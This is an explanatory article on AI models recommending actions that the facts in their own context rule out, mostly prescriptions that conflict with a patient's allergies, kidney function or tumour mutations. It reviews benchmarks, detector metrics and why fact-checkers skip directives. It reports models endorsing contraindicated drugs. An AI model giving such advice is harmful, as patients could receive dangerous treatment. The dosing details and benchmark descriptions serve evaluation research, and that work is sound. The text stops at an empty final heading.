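# Detecting AI Recommendations That Contradict the Information in Their Own Context

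## What it means for a recommendation to contradict its context

A context-contradicting recommendation is advice from an AI language model to take an action that the information supplied to the model rules out. A language model is a program that produces text in reply to text it receives, which often includes the facts that should settle the answer, such as a patient's chart or a company's refund policy. Most research on this failure comes from medicine. *Addressing Benchmarking Gaps in Large Language Models for Health and Medicine* (Pan, Jian and colleagues, 2025) describes models moving quickly into consumer products such as ChatGPT Health and into tools for clinicians. Pharmacologists had classified the human version of the mistake years earlier.

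A patient with a chest infection has a record containing the line "Allergies: penicillin (anaphylaxis)". Anaphylaxis is a sudden and sometimes fatal allergic reaction. Her doctor pastes the record into a model and asks what to prescribe, and the model answers "Start amoxicillin 500 mg every 8 hours". This is a good answer in most respects, but it conflicts with her allergy. FDA's *Highlights of Prescribing Information* for Amoxil, the US regulator's label for a brand of amoxicillin, gives the same dose for an adult with an infection of the lower airways. It also describes amoxicillin as a "penicillin-class antibacterial" and lists an earlier anaphylactic reaction to a penicillin as a reason not to use the drug.

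### The definition

The context is everything the model receives before it answers, including instructions, records, documents that a search has fetched, and earlier turns of the conversation. A stated fact is information written explicitly in the context, here the allergy line. A recommendation is a part of the answer that endorses an action, so "Amoxicillin is the usual choice, but she cannot have it" is not a recommendation of amoxicillin. Bridging knowledge is the domain knowledge a reader needs to see the conflict, in this case that amoxicillin is a penicillin, which the record does not state.

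Write C for the context, K for domain knowledge, a for an action and y for the model's output. The output is a context-contradicting recommendation when both of these hold:

$$C \wedge K \Rightarrow O(\neg a) \qquad \text{and} \qquad y \text{ endorses } a$$

where O(¬a) means that a ought not to happen. In words, the context and ordinary domain knowledge together imply that nobody should take the action, and the output recommends it anyway. For the patient above, the reasoning runs:

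1. She had anaphylaxis after penicillin (from C).
2. Amoxicillin is a penicillin (from K).
3. Someone who has had anaphylaxis after one penicillin should not receive another (from K).
4. So she should not receive amoxicillin.

The implication is weaker than a mathematical proof, because an extra premise can undo it. If a later note in the same record reports that an allergist tested her and removed the allergy label, step 4 no longer follows. C therefore has to be the whole context, and a detector that looks only at the allergy field can be wrong about it. (Whether the record is itself correct is a separate problem; the definition takes the stated facts as given.)

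The recommended action also has to be described specifically enough to show whether the context contradicts it. According to the Amoxil label, a glomerular filtration rate of 22 mL/min, which indicates severe kidney impairment, rules out the 875 mg dose but still allows 500 mg every 12 hours. Phenylketonuria, an inherited disorder in which the body cannot process the amino acid phenylalanine, is a reason to avoid the chewable tablets, which contain it, but not the liquid. In both cases, "amoxicillin" alone is too vague a description of what the model recommended.

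*Medication errors* (Aronson, 2009) divides the same information into three types of knowledge. It is general knowledge that penicillins can cause allergic reactions, specific knowledge that a given patient is allergic, and expert knowledge that co-fluampicil, a combination antibiotic, contains penicillins. A prescriber who lacks any one of these can give co-fluampicil to an allergic patient. In the notation above, the specific knowledge is in C and the rest is in K. A model that contradicts its context has, by definition, received the specific fact, so either some of K is missing or the failure resembles what Aronson calls a memory-based error: "giving penicillin, knowing the patient to be allergic, but forgetting". For allergies the second explanation looks more common, since in *RxEval* (2026), a prescribing test, 117 of 137 such errors disappeared when the testers repeated the allergy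 list at the end of the prompt.

### Errors that look similar

A model fabricates a fact when it writes that the patient took amoxicillin last year without trouble, but her record has no such entry. It omits a warning when it rightly prescribes amoxicillin to somebody with no allergies but leaves out the label's instruction to stop the drug if a reaction occurs. It shows medical ignorance when it recommends ten times the normal dose for a patient whose record contains nothing unusual. This last recommendation is wrong based on K alone, so it contradicts no stated fact.

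Advice can also go beyond the context without going against it. *Chatbot To Help Patients Understand Their Health* describes *Chatbot To Help Patients Understand Their Health* (2025)

A chatbot recommended anti-nausea drugs to a patient whose discharge note listed none. The patient presumably had cancer, so the drugs may well have been appropriate. The note neither supported nor excluded them, so a check for unsupported content should flag the advice, but a check for contradiction should not.

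Existing taxonomies divide the errors somewhat differently. Pan and colleagues sort medical errors into seven categories, including false medical facts, harmful recommendations, and "neglect, distortion, or fabrication of provided context". The amoxicillin answer fits both of the last two, and the context category also includes invented facts. Neither category's rate measures how often recommendations contradict their context.

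### Conflicts in the text and conflicts that need bridging knowledge

If a record reads "do not give amoxicillin" and the answer reads "give amoxicillin", a reader with no medical training can spot the contradiction. *Trust but Verify* (2026) documents a similar case, in which a model with internet search retrieved material listing the painkiller rofecoxib as withdrawn but still chose it as the answer to a multiple-choice question. The paper's account of the failure also allows for a model that never searches for the drug's current status. That case would fall outside the definition, because the context would not include the drug's withdrawal.

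Recognising the contradiction in the penicillin case requires one linking fact, which people also miss. *Evaluating Eye Tracking Technology in Nursing Education*, a 2025 review, summarises a study in which Amster and colleagues watched nursing students administer medication and found that 40% gave the contraindicated drug. Students who caught the error had similar eye movements to those who missed it. The errors came mainly from gaps in pharmacological knowledge, such as not recognising amoxicillin as a penicillin.

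A program that compares wording can detect that "give amoxicillin" contradicts "do not give amoxicillin", but it needs a drug dictionary or a model that has learned drug classes to detect that it also contradicts "penicillin (anaphylaxis)". The kidney example requires more, since the program has to compare the patient's value of 22 with a cut-off of 30 that appears only on the label.

### Prohibitions and cautions

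*Specific requirements on content and format of labeling*, a US federal regulation published online in the eCFR, reserves the heading "contraindications" for situations in which the risk of using a drug "clearly outweighs any possible benefit", such as known hypersensitivity to the drug. A prohibition of this kind makes the implication in the definition hold.

A caution leaves the decision with the clinician. According to the Amoxil label, amoxicillin may further slow blood clotting in people who take oral anticoagulants, and it raises the risk of a rash in people who take allopurinol, a gout drug. A doctor can accept either risk and monitor the patient. So if the record lists an anticoagulant and the model recommends amoxicillin without mentioning the clotting risk, it has omitted a warning but has not contradicted its context.

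The label's headings don't cleanly separate prohibitions from cautions. The advice that amoxicillin "should not be administered" to patients with mononucleosis appears under warnings, not contraindications. Combining the drug with probenecid is "not recommended", which is weaker wording but still advises against it. The contraindication for patients with an earlier reaction covers serious reactions, so a record that reads only "penicillin: rash" is probably a reason to ask how serious the reaction was before ruling the drug out. Anyone who builds a test set has to decide in advance which of these cases count as contradictions, and two teams that decide differently will report different error rates for the same model.

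### Why fact-checkers can miss a bad recommendation

A directive such as "Start amoxicillin" is neither true nor false, so it passes many checks for hallucination, the usual name for model output that is false or unsupported by its sources.

*VERISCORE* (Song, Kim and Iyyer, 2024) describes the common procedure, in which a checker breaks an answer into short claims, retrieves evidence for each, and judges the claim against it. Two earlier systems, FActScore and SAFE, extracted everything in the text, including hypotheticals and subjective remarks, so they could penalise models for sentences that no evidence could settle. To avoid this, *VERISCORE* extracts only verifiable claims, each of which describes an event or a state. Its extractor ignores advice, along with fiction and opinion.

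Metropolitansky and Larson (2025), in *Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims*, built a similar filter into Claimify, an extraction tool from Microsoft Research. Claimify labelled a sentence advising travellers to walk or use public transport instead of renting a car as having no verifiable content, because it recommended an action. Sentences with that label are excluded from every later stage. Factcheck-GPT, one of the systems in their comparison, also classifies imperatives as non-claims. The filter is still in use. The extraction prompt in *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning* (2025) limits extraction to objectively verifiable facts and provides a fixed reply for texts that contain none.

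Suppose such a checker receives this answer: "Amoxicillin is a penicillin-class antibacterial. It treats infections of the lower respiratory tract. Start amoxicillin 500 mg every 8 hours." The checker extracts the first two sentences, confirms both, and discards the third. The answer gets a perfect score for factual precision, even though its first sentence states the bridging fact that makes the third dangerous.

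Definitions of hallucination also tend to focus on claims rather than conduct. *Decision Models as Judges for Hallucination Detection* (Liu, Xue and colleagues, 2026) defines context inconsistency as claims that conflict with the supplied context or lack support in it. Its separate category for broken instructions covers a response's conduct, but an allergy entry is not an instruction. *Hallucination Detection and Mitigation in Large Language Models* (Pesaranghader and Li, 2026) illustrates contextual fact-checking with another statement that can be false, a model giving an interest rate of 4.25% when the retrieved figure is 5.00%.

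How often this lets a dangerous prescription through is unclear. The argument is based on how the extractors are designed, and Metropolitansky and Larson tested theirs on 396 general-interest answers from Microsoft's Copilot, not on prescriptions. Models also tend to justify their advice, and a justification such as "she has no relevant allergies" is a claim that a checker with access to her record can refute. A developer can also turn the directive into a claim, such as "amoxicillin is safe for this patient", before checking it. This works only if the claim mentions the patient and the evidence includes her record. If the claim leaves her out, it becomes "amoxicillin treats chest infections", which a web search will confirm even if the drug is unsafe for her.

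### Measuring a detector

A detector takes a context and a recommendation and either raises a flag or stays silent. Flagging amoxicillin for the allergic patient is a hit, and letting it through is a miss. Flagging amoxicillin for a patient who can safely take it is a false alarm, and letting that through is a correct pass. Three measures follow from counting these outcomes:

- Sensitivity, also called recall, is hits divided by hits plus misses: the share of bad recommendations that the detector catches.
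- Specificity is correct passes divided by correct passes plus false alarms: the share of acceptable recommendations that it leaves alone.
- Precision is hits divided by hits plus false alarms: the share of flags that are right.

A detector that flags every prescription has perfect sensitivity and zero specificity, so neither number means much alone. Averages can mislead too. Liu and colleagues ran several judges on 2,675 responses, of which 943 conflicted with their source material or lacked support in it. Two judges, a cheap classifier called pplx and the general-purpose model gpt-6-sol, tied at about 82.7% on balanced accuracy, the mean of sensitivity and specificity. The published error rates imply roughly these counts:

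| | pplx | gpt-6-sol |
|---|---|---|
| Hits | 646 | 887 |
| Misses | 297 | 56 |
| False alarms | 55 | 499 |
| Correct passes | 1,677 | 1,233 |
| Sensitivity | 68.5% | 94.1% |
| Specificity | 96.8% | 71.2% |
| Precision | 92% | 64% |

The classifier misses almost a third of the bad responses, and more than a third of gpt-6-sol's flags are wrong, so the two tools would cause very different problems in a hospital.

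Precision also depends on how common the failure is. About 35% of the responses in that test were bad. If only 1 recommendation in 100 contradicted its context and the judges kept the same sensitivity and specificity, then among 10,000 recommendations pplx would catch about 69 of the 100 bad ones and raise about 317 false alarms, for a precision of 18%. The larger model would catch 94 and raise about 2,850 false alarms, for a precision of 3%. Pan and colleagues' detector for medical errors had 79.8% precision and 83.2% recall on 260 cases, half of which were bad. Its precision would also fall on a ward where most advice is sound.

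## Stated facts that models overlook or fail to apply

A model can receive a fact that should settle a question and still answer as if the fact were absent. The fact may be in a part of a long record that the model uses poorly. A familiar pairing, such as a drug and the disease it treats, may outweigh a detail about one patient. The model may also state a safety rule correctly but apply it to someone the rule does not cover. The fact's position in the record is the best-known explanation, but it accounts for the allergy errors in *RxEval* less well than it first seems to.

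### A prescribing test built from hospital records

*RxEval* draws on MIMIC-IV, a database of patient records from a US hospital. Each of its 1,547 questions covers one moment in a hospital stay when a doctor ordered drugs. The model receives a patient profile with medical history, allergies and home medicines, followed by a dated list of laboratory results, procedures, scans and drug orders since admission. It then chooses from a list of drugs, each with a dose and a route such as oral or intravenous. The correct options are the drugs the doctor ordered, about two per question on average, and each list also includes five wrong options.

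A model from the GPT-5 series wrote the wrong options. It first set out the reasoning behind the doctor's order. In one example, a scan suggests pneumonia, so the patient needs an antibiotic. A penicillin allergy rules out penicillins and related drugs, and kidney failure requires an adjusted dose, which leads to levofloxacin. The model then dropped or altered a step and prescribed again. Without the allergy step, the natural choice is amoxicillin-clavulanate, which becomes a wrong option. A further check removed options that a reader could rule out without the patient's record, such as nitrofurantoin, which doesn't treat pneumonia in any patient.

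A licensed physician reviewed 95 of the wrong options and judged 92 clearly inappropriate, three debatable and none appropriate. This is reassuring, although the review had only one reviewer and covered only 19 of the prescribing moments.

*RxEval* tested 16 models. In the selection below, precision is the share of chosen drugs that were correct, recall is the share of correct drugs that the model chose, and F1 combines the two. Exact match requires the whole set to be right.

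| Model | F1 | Exact match | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3.1-Pro | 77.1 | 46.1 | 76.5 | 84.6 |
| GPT-5 | 71.8 | 48.7 | 80.4 | 69.0 |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 70.6 | 36.1 | 67.1 | 85.8 |
| GPT-4o | 58.9 | 21.7 | 57.9 | 68.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 45.2 | 1.4 | 36.7 | 71.5 |
| Random choice | 31.3 | 1.1 | 26.7 | 50.0 |

Gemini-3.1-Pro and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct mark the top and bottom of the F1 range. (The paper's summary gives 46.1% as the best exact match, but its own results put GPT-5 at 48.7%.)

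These scores don't measure how often models make recommendations that contradict the context, because some wrong options are drugs that the patient doesn't need yet. But they do suggest that medical knowledge is not the main obstacle. All eight proprietary models score above 89% on MedQA, a set of medical licensing questions, and medical fine-tuning added at most 2.2 points of F1 on *RxEval*. Removing the patient profile from the prompt lowered GPT-5-Mini's F1 from 71.3 to 62.9, so the model could get most of its score without the patient's allergies or history.

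The paper describes two kinds of failure in strong models. In an oversight error, the model misses information in the record. GPT-5.4 chose enoxaparin, a blood thinner, for a patient with a documented heparin allergy, and Gemini-3.1-Pro chose concentrated glucose for a patient whose blood glucose was already high. In a reasoning error, the model fails to draw a conclusion from information in the record. GPT-5.4 chose intravenous magnesium, which the kidneys clear, for a patient whose creatinine level indicated poor kidney function. Gemini-3.1-Pro treated high blood pressure caused by alcohol withdrawal as a separate disease.

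These four cases are illustrative, so they can't show which kind of error is more common. The boundary between the kinds is also less clear than the paper suggests. It says that avoiding oversight errors takes no reasoning, but a reader must know that enoxaparin is a form of heparin to see the error in the first one.

### Repeating the allergy list

*RxEval* then tested whether models choose forbidden drugs because they lack knowledge or because they fail to use the allergy field. It took the 70 questions in which Gemini-3-Flash had picked a drug listed in that field and the 67 in which Gemini-2.5-Flash had done so. That is between 4% and 5% of all questions for each model, and the rate must be higher among the questions that offered such a drug. *RxEval* copied the allergy list to the end of the prompt, just before the space for the answer, and ran the questions again. Gemini-3-Flash then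 avoided every drug on the list in 59 of its 70 cases, and Gemini-2.5-Flash did so in 58 of its 67, which together make up the 117 corrected errors out of 137.

This is good evidence that missing knowledge was not the cause. If a model did not know how to connect the allergy entry with the drug, a second copy of the entry would not help. But the cases may have required little of this knowledge, since the drug was one "listed in the patient's allergy field", so the result may not extend to pairs such as heparin and enoxaparin.

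The team interprets the result as the models' failure to attend to the allergy field earlier in a long prompt. In the technical sense, attention is the mechanism by which a language model weights earlier text as it produces each new word. The probe recorded only that the answers changed when the prompt changed. It did not measure attention weights, and other explanations would also fit the result.

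Chance is one possible explanation for the corrections. The team selected only failures, so any random variation between runs would look like improvement, and they didn't report a plain rerun, which would have easily settled the question. Chance probably explains little of the 85% correction rate, because they ran the models at temperature 0, which makes outputs nearly repeatable.

Emphasis is harder to rule out as an explanation, because repeating the allergy list right before the answer suggests that allergies matter to this question. *Not All Answers Are Contextually Persuadable* (2026) gives examples in which repeating an assertion in the context was enough to change a model's answer.

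Repetition also helps models on tasks unrelated to allergies. In *Prompt Repetition Improves Non-Reasoning LLMs*, Leviathan, Kalman and Matias (2025) gave seven models two copies of each prompt in a single input. Accuracy rose significantly in 47 of 70 combinations of model and test and fell significantly in none. Padding the prompt with full stops to the same length did not help. They attribute the gain to the fact that models process text from left to right, and so process the early part of a prompt without access to what comes later. In *RxEval*, the allergy list precedes the drug options. A second copy of the list at the end lets the model process it after the options.

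The size of this general effect depends on the task. In *Replay Before You Reply* (2026), repeating the question raised the average accuracy of Qwen2.5-32B by 3.09 points when the prompt asked for a direct answer, but by only 0.67 points under default prompts. Gains of that size would not correct 85% of a model's errors. But when Leviathan and colleagues asked Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite for the 25th name in a list of 50, repetition raised its accuracy from 21% to 97%. Checking a drug against an allergy list is closer to looking up a name than to solving a maths problem, so repetition could explain much of the improvement here too.

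The team counted a case as fixed if the model no longer chose a drug on the allergy list, whether or not the rest of the answer was right. A model that began avoiding antibiotics in general would therefore pass. A stronger probe would include separate runs that leave the questions unchanged, repeat some other part of the profile, or move the allergy list to the end without duplicating it. It would also include matched controls in which the patient can safely take the drug. If moving the list worked as well as copying it, and the controls stayed correct, there would be much stronger evidence that the model had failed to use the earlier entry.

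### Position and length

Researchers usually study position by moving one relevant passage through a long prompt and measuring how accuracy changes. Older models did best with the passage at the beginning or end and worst with it in the middle, where GPT-3.5's accuracy could drop by more than 20 points. *Lost in the Middle* (2025) attributes this pattern to the kinds of retrieval that a model's task data require, rather than to a loss of information. That is at least consistent with the allergy probe, in which the models could use the entry once it appeared again.

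The effect has shrunk in newer models. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models*, gave models 20 documents, one of which contained the answer. For English questions, the accuracy gap between the best and worst positions was 2.1 points for GPT-5.2, 2.7 for DeepSeek-V4, and 6.8 for Qwen3-1.7B, a very small model. Accuracy varied even less with position when models reasoned at length before answering. However, the study used general questions and unrelated documents, whereas a patient's record contains many similar entries that a model could confuse.

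*Inhibitory Attention for Clinical Long-Context Reasoning* (Basu, 2026) tested for the effect in real patient records, which averaged about 78,000 tokens (a token is a word or part of a word). The study divided each record's timeline into tenths and compared six models' accuracy according to which tenth contained the answer to a clinician's question. Accuracy was highest, at 59.5%, when the answer lay 20–30% of the way through and lowest, at 37.6%, when it lay 70–80% of the way through, a difference of 21.9 percentage points.

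This is weak evidence for a large clinical version of the same problem. Basu defines the middle of the record as 30–70%, so the tenths with the highest and lowest accuracy both lie outside it. Average accuracy was 43.2% in the middle and 45.2% outside it. Picking the best and worst of ten groups after seeing the results also guarantees some gap, and the confidence intervals for these two overlap. Basu did not test the same fact in different positions, so the questions in one tenth may have been harder than those in another. The models were also old, consisting of GPT-4 variants and three small open models.

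Position is an even less plausible explanation for the allergy errors. In *RxEval*, the allergy field is near the very top of the prompt, one of the places where models usually do well. The median prompt is 3,111 tokens, which is short by current standards. When a prompt was too long for a model, the team cut the oldest events and kept the profile, so the allergy list was still there. If location mattered, the problem was probably the distance between the list and the answer, rather than a tendency to miss information in the middle of the prompt.

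Length alone can also reduce accuracy. In *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval*, Du, Tian and colleagues (2025) took short problems that models could already solve and inserted irrelevant text between the evidence and the question. With prompts of 30,000 tokens, Llama-3.1-8B could recite the evidence word for word for 970 of 1,000 multiple-choice problems, but its accuracy was 24.2% lower than on the short versions. Accuracy still fell when the researchers replaced the irrelevant text with blank space or put the evidence immediately before the question.

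Length alone does not seem to explain the errors in the allergy probe, because repeating the list corrected most of them even though it made the prompt slightly longer. The comparison with Du and colleagues' results is loose, because they used maths, coding and general-knowledge problems, and the effect of length varied widely between models. GPT-4o lost only one point on the multiple-choice problems with 30,000 tokens of blank space.

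*RxEval* offers some evidence that models can perform worse with longer records. Its questions from late in a hospital stay include about 31 recorded events on average, compared with eight for early ones. Gemini-3-Flash's F1 falls from 75.1 on early questions to 68.3 on late ones, while GPT-5's stays about the same. But prescribing decisions may also be harder for patients who have been in hospital longer, so record length may not be the cause of the drop.

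### Familiar associations

A model learns which drugs go with which diseases from its training text, which covers uses more often than contraindications. *LABEL* (2026) found that Wikipedia and PubMed, a database of biomedical research, state what a drug treats more than twice as often as they state who should not take it, while FDA labels cover both equally. The same study tested five Qwen2.5 models on 1,800 facts about drugs and diseases. The largest model was 18.3 points more accurate than the smallest on uses, but only 5.0 points more accurate on contraindications.

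This could explain why models so readily suggest amoxicillin for a "chest infection", while the allergy that rules it out influences them less. The evidence is indirect because the study measured what models had learned, not how they weigh it against a patient's record. The largest model in the study also had 14 billion parameters, far fewer than the leading systems.

*Contextual Cue Susceptibility in Clinical AI*, by Nadkarni and Omar, directly tested how models weigh facts when making a diagnosis. Each case had one most probable diagnosis, and a second version added a single detail that suggested a rarer one. For example, a 22-year-old man with fever, cough and muscle pain most likely has an ordinary respiratory infection, but a recent trip to Nigeria suggests malaria. On the 21 cases given to both models and humans, models chose the rarer diagnosis 84.9% of the time with the added detail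 and 1.4% without it. Clinicians and medical students chose it 27.8% of the time with the detail and 2.0% without it. The three strongest models chose it 59.4% of the time with the detail, which was better than the other models but still much worse than the humans.

The models here gave a stated detail too much weight, whereas in the allergy cases they gave one too little. In both, a strong association seems to have led the models to overlook the other information. Unlike the allergy errors, though, choosing malaria doesn't contradict the information in this man's case, because malaria was possible and a sensible doctor would want to test for it. The researchers also switched off the models' extended reasoning, which may have made them more suggestible. When the researchers instructed the three strongest models to consider how common each disease is, their rate fell from 50.7% to 25.6% on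 the full set of 100 cases.

*The Cough That Broke 12 LLMs* (Polevikov, 2026) describes a short prompt by the physician Peter Farag in which the conflict is clearer. A woman with asthma starts coughing. She later sees her doctor for a routine check, forgets to mention the cough, and leaves with a new prescription for enalapril, a blood-pressure drug. The question is what triggered the cough. Enalapril belongs to a class of drugs well known for causing dry cough, but she was coughing before she had taken any.

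In September 2025, all eight models that Farag tried blamed enalapril, and some advised stopping it. The timeline rules out enalapril as the cause, and stopping it would leave the patient's blood pressure untreated. Farag repeated the test with 13 models in March 2026. Gemini 3.1 Pro was right every time, Grok 4.20 was right on some runs, and the other 11 models failed every time. The article's headline figure of 12 failures includes Grok 4.20.

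The article's figures for Grok are inconsistent. Polevikov reports 40 runs, with success rates of 2.5% for those under 33 seconds and 97.5% for those over. A 2.5% rate requires at least 40 runs in the faster group, which would leave none in the slower group. The vignette illustrates well how a familiar pattern can override a stated order of events, but an informal test of one prompt provides little evidence of how often this happens.

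### Rules that no longer apply

A model that correctly warns about a drug may have used the patient's record, or it may give the same warning for every patient. A counterfactual pair, which is two versions of a case that differ in a fact that should change the answer, can help show which is happening. *Evaluating Counterfactual Sensitivity to Patient Information in Medication-Safety Reasoning* (Hou, Liu and colleagues, 2026) built such pairs from published safety rules, including the Beers Criteria, a US list of drugs that are risky for older adults.

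Their test has 284 questions about fixed cases and 183 in which they changed a fact that decides whether a rule applies, such as age, pregnancy or kidney function. Experts checked every question. The changed cases include 89 linked pairs, and both versions in a pair have the same candidate drugs. Each model answered the two versions separately, so it was never shown what had changed.

One of the rules is to reduce the dose of tramadol, an opioid painkiller, in older adults whose creatinine clearance is below 30 mL/min. Creatinine clearance measures kidney function, and lower values are worse. The question describes a 73-year-old man with a clearance of 52 and asks which of several painkillers needs a lower dose because of his kidneys. The correct answer is none of them. Lingshu-32B, a medical model, chose tramadol even though it cited the value of 52 in its explanation.

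All 28 models did worse on changed cases than on fixed ones, and their average accuracy fell from 63.6% to 45.1%. In the table, "rule applies" covers questions where the changed fact should trigger a warning, and "rule lifted" covers those where it should remove one.

| Model | Fixed cases | Changed cases | Rule applies | Rule lifted | Both in a pair correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of 28 models | 63.6 | 45.1 | 57.7 | 37.1 | 20.0 |
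| Gemini-3.1-Pro | 87.7 | 69.9 | 74.6 | 77.9 | 48.3 |
| GPT-5 | 83.5 | 63.4 | 70.4 | 61.8 | 38.2 |
| Claude-Sonnet-4.6 | 74.6 | 48.1 | 62.0 | 35.3 | 21.3 |
| MedGemma-27B | 67.6 | 51.4 | 76.1 | 32.4 | 23.6 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 44.7 | 33.3 | 53.5 | 10.3 | 5.6 |

Of the 28 models, 25 were better at activating a warning than at lifting one. MedGemma-27B, the medically trained counterpart of Gemma-3-27B, scored about 22 points higher than Gemma-3-27B on both kinds of question, so medical training left the gap between them nearly unchanged. Gemini-3.1-Pro, the strongest model, was one of the three exceptions, so the weakness does not seem to be inherent in language models. However, Gemini-3.1-Pro still answered both questions correctly in fewer than half of the pairs.

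Results also varied with the kind of fact. Models averaged 84.5% on changed cases that depended on pregnancy, where a single word often points to a well-known danger, but 30.0% on rules that depend on whether the patient has a particular condition.

The fixed and changed cases contain different mixes of questions, so the fall between them does not measure sensitivity to the patient alone. The comparison within pairs is better, but it may also be flawed. When a rule no longer applies, the right answer is often "None of the above", so a model that avoids that option in any multiple-choice test would appear to be still applying the warning. Open-ended questions, which have no such option, would help distinguish avoiding the option from failing to drop the warning.

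Repeating an outdated warning can contradict the context, just as recommending a dangerous prescription can. Suppose the woman's record contains the note in which the allergist removes her penicillin label and identifies amoxicillin as the right drug for her infection. If a model tells her doctor to withhold it, the action a in the definition is "withhold amoxicillin", which the stated facts rule out. This advice could lead her doctor to prescribe a less suitable antibiotic.

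A recommendation can be more cautious than the facts require without contradicting them. A doctor might start the man with back pain on a low dose of tramadol because he is 73, and nothing in his record forbids that. His record does contradict the claim that his kidneys require a low dose. If his pain then stays uncontrolled because the model keeps recommending a lower dose for his kidneys, the advice itself also contradicts his record.

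A detector that only checks whether the model recommended a forbidden drug will miss cases where the model wrongly advises against a drug the patient can take. Tests made up only of dangerous prescriptions miss them too. A model that advised every patient against penicillins would never recommend one to an allergic patient, but it would give the wrong advice to a patient whose allergist had cleared her to take them.

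## Facts that models state correctly but do not act on

A model can state a fact correctly when asked about it, yet recommend an action that the fact rules out. In the penicillin case, such a model would confirm that the woman should not take amoxicillin, then recommend it when her doctor asked for a treatment. Researchers have looked for this pattern by asking models about the fact separately, training classifiers on the models' internal activations, and comparing their written reasoning with their decisions. The results show that a gap exists, but the evidence that models know the right answer and fail to use it is weaker than it first seems.

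### Drugs that a mutation makes ineffective

The most detailed study, *From Mutation to Medication* (Ashrafi and Daneshjou, 2026), tested whether models recommend cancer drugs that a patient's tumour resists. A tumour's mutations can make it respond to a drug or resist it. For example, imatinib does not work against a tumour with the ABL1 T315I mutation. The study drew 1,464 resistance cases from five databases in which experts record how mutations affect treatment, and collected 58,910 judgements from ten models.

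Each prompt described a 62-year-old with metastatic cancer, named a mutation and a drug the doctors were considering, and asked whether the drug was "clinically actionable" for that mutation. The model could strongly recommend the drug, suggest considering it, report insufficient evidence, or advise against it. Ashrafi and Daneshjou counted the first two answers as endorsement.

The main results use 312 resistance cases from one database, CIViC. The same database supplied 418 controls, in which the mutation makes the tumour sensitive to the drug, so endorsing the drug is correct.

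Database entries can mislead anyone who reads only their structured fields. A simple extraction lists ponatinib as unsuitable for the T315I mutation, although ponatinib treats cancers with that mutation. Ashrafi and Daneshjou therefore dropped resistance entries that named no particular mutation, or whose descriptions showed that the resistance depended on something else, such as a second mutation. This cut one of the smaller databases from 88 resistance cases to 20 but left CIViC unchanged.

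The baseline prompt named the mutation but not the resistance it causes, so the model had to supply that link itself. The link is often obscure because 143 of the 312 cases rest on preclinical evidence, with no results from patients. A wrong answer may therefore reflect a lack of knowledge. In the definition's notation, the mutation is in C, but many of these resistance findings are too specialised to count as ordinary domain knowledge K. Only a later arm of the study, which added the evidence to the prompt, tests whether models contradict their context.

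### Why the raw rates mean little

At baseline, models endorsed between 21.8% and 81.4% of the drugs that the tumours resist. Qwen 2.5 7B, a small open model, had the highest rate, but it also endorsed 82.3% of the controls. Because it endorsed about four in five drugs whatever the mutation did, its 81.4% doesn't show how it handles resistance.

To correct for this, Ashrafi and Daneshjou compared resistance cases with controls that share the same gene and the same level of evidence. Call each such group a cell. Their matched difference is

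$$\Delta = \frac{\sum_c n_c\,(S_c - R_c)}{\sum_c n_c}$$

where S_c is the percentage of controls in cell c that the model endorsed, R_c is the percentage of resistance cases that it endorsed, and n_c is the number of resistance cases in the cell. A model that endorsed every control and no resisted drug would score 100, and a model that ignored the mutation would score about 0.

The published results allow a worked example for a simpler version that matches on evidence level only. For GPT-4o they are:

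| Evidence for resistance | Resistance cases | Controls endorsed minus resisted drugs endorsed |
|---|---|---|
| Clinical studies | 40 | +44 points |
| Case reports | 126 | +19 points |
| Preclinical | 143 | +11 points |

The weighted average is (40 × 44 + 126 × 19 + 143 × 11) / 309, or 18.5 points. This excludes three cases with the strongest evidence because there are too few to compare. Matching on the gene as well lowers the average to 16.7. The raw gap between GPT-4o's two endorsement rates is 25.7 points, so differences between the two sets of cases account for about a third of it.

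All figures in the next table are percentages except the matched difference, which is in percentage points and is matched on both gene and evidence level. The last column comes from the arm that supplied the evidence.

| Model | Resisted drug endorsed | Control drug endorsed | Matched difference | Resisted drug endorsed, evidence supplied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 23.7 | 70.1 | +39.7 | 10.3 |
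| GPT-5 | 21.8 | 68.2 | +38.9 | 15.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 29.5 | 69.4 | +35.9 | 6.1 |
| o4-mini | 21.8 | 61.7 | +29.0 | 8.7 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 44.6 | 79.4 | +23.0 | 18.3 |
| GPT-4.1 | 35.3 | 71.1 | +21.8 | 14.4 |
| GPT-4o | 54.2 | 79.9 | +16.7 | 17.6 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 72.4 | 86.8 | +5.3 | 23.1 |
| MedGemma 4B | 34.6 | 58.9 | +4.1 | not run |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 81.4 | 82.3 | −2.1 | not run |

MedGemma 4B, a small medical model, shows why the gene has to match. It endorsed fewer resisted drugs than GPT-4o, and matching on evidence level alone gives it a difference of 23.0 points. Within the same gene, the difference falls to 4.1 points, with a confidence interval that includes zero. The model seems to have responded to familiar genes and drugs without using the particular mutation.

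A model with a high matched difference can still be unsafe. GPT-5 separates the two kinds of case far better than GPT-4o and endorses fewer resisted drugs, but its endorsements of them are firmer. It strongly recommended a resisted drug in 11.9% of cases, compared with 5.8% for GPT-4o.

The matched difference is also exploratory. Before running any model, Ashrafi and Daneshjou registered a different test, a regression that compared cases with the same gene and drug. On the genes they had held back for confirmation, that test was significant for only three of nine models. They chose the matched difference after seeing this result, as they acknowledge. The large gaps in the table, such as the one between Claude Opus 5 and Qwen, are probably real, but the order of neighbouring models is not reliable.

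### Which database holds the right answer

Some of the answers counted as baseline errors may not be wrong. Ashrafi and Daneshjou looked up the 312 CIViC cases in OncoKB, another expert database. OncoKB had assessments for 175 of them and confirmed resistance to the drug in only 41. Without the evidence in their context, o4-mini endorsed none of the drugs in those 41 cases, and GPT-4.1, Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash endorsed one each.

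Other models still did badly on the agreed cases. Claude Haiku 4.5 strongly recommended the drug in 39.0% of them, and Qwen endorsed it in 95.1%. The sample covers only eight genes, so these percentages are rough.

No clinician answered the vignettes, so nobody knows whether an endorsement rate of 21.8% is worse than hospital specialists would achieve. Ashrafi and Daneshjou prepared a sample of 50 cases for clinicians to review but did not get the verdicts in time. The vignettes also leave out earlier treatments, which a specialist would want to know before choosing a drug.

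### Putting the evidence in the prompt

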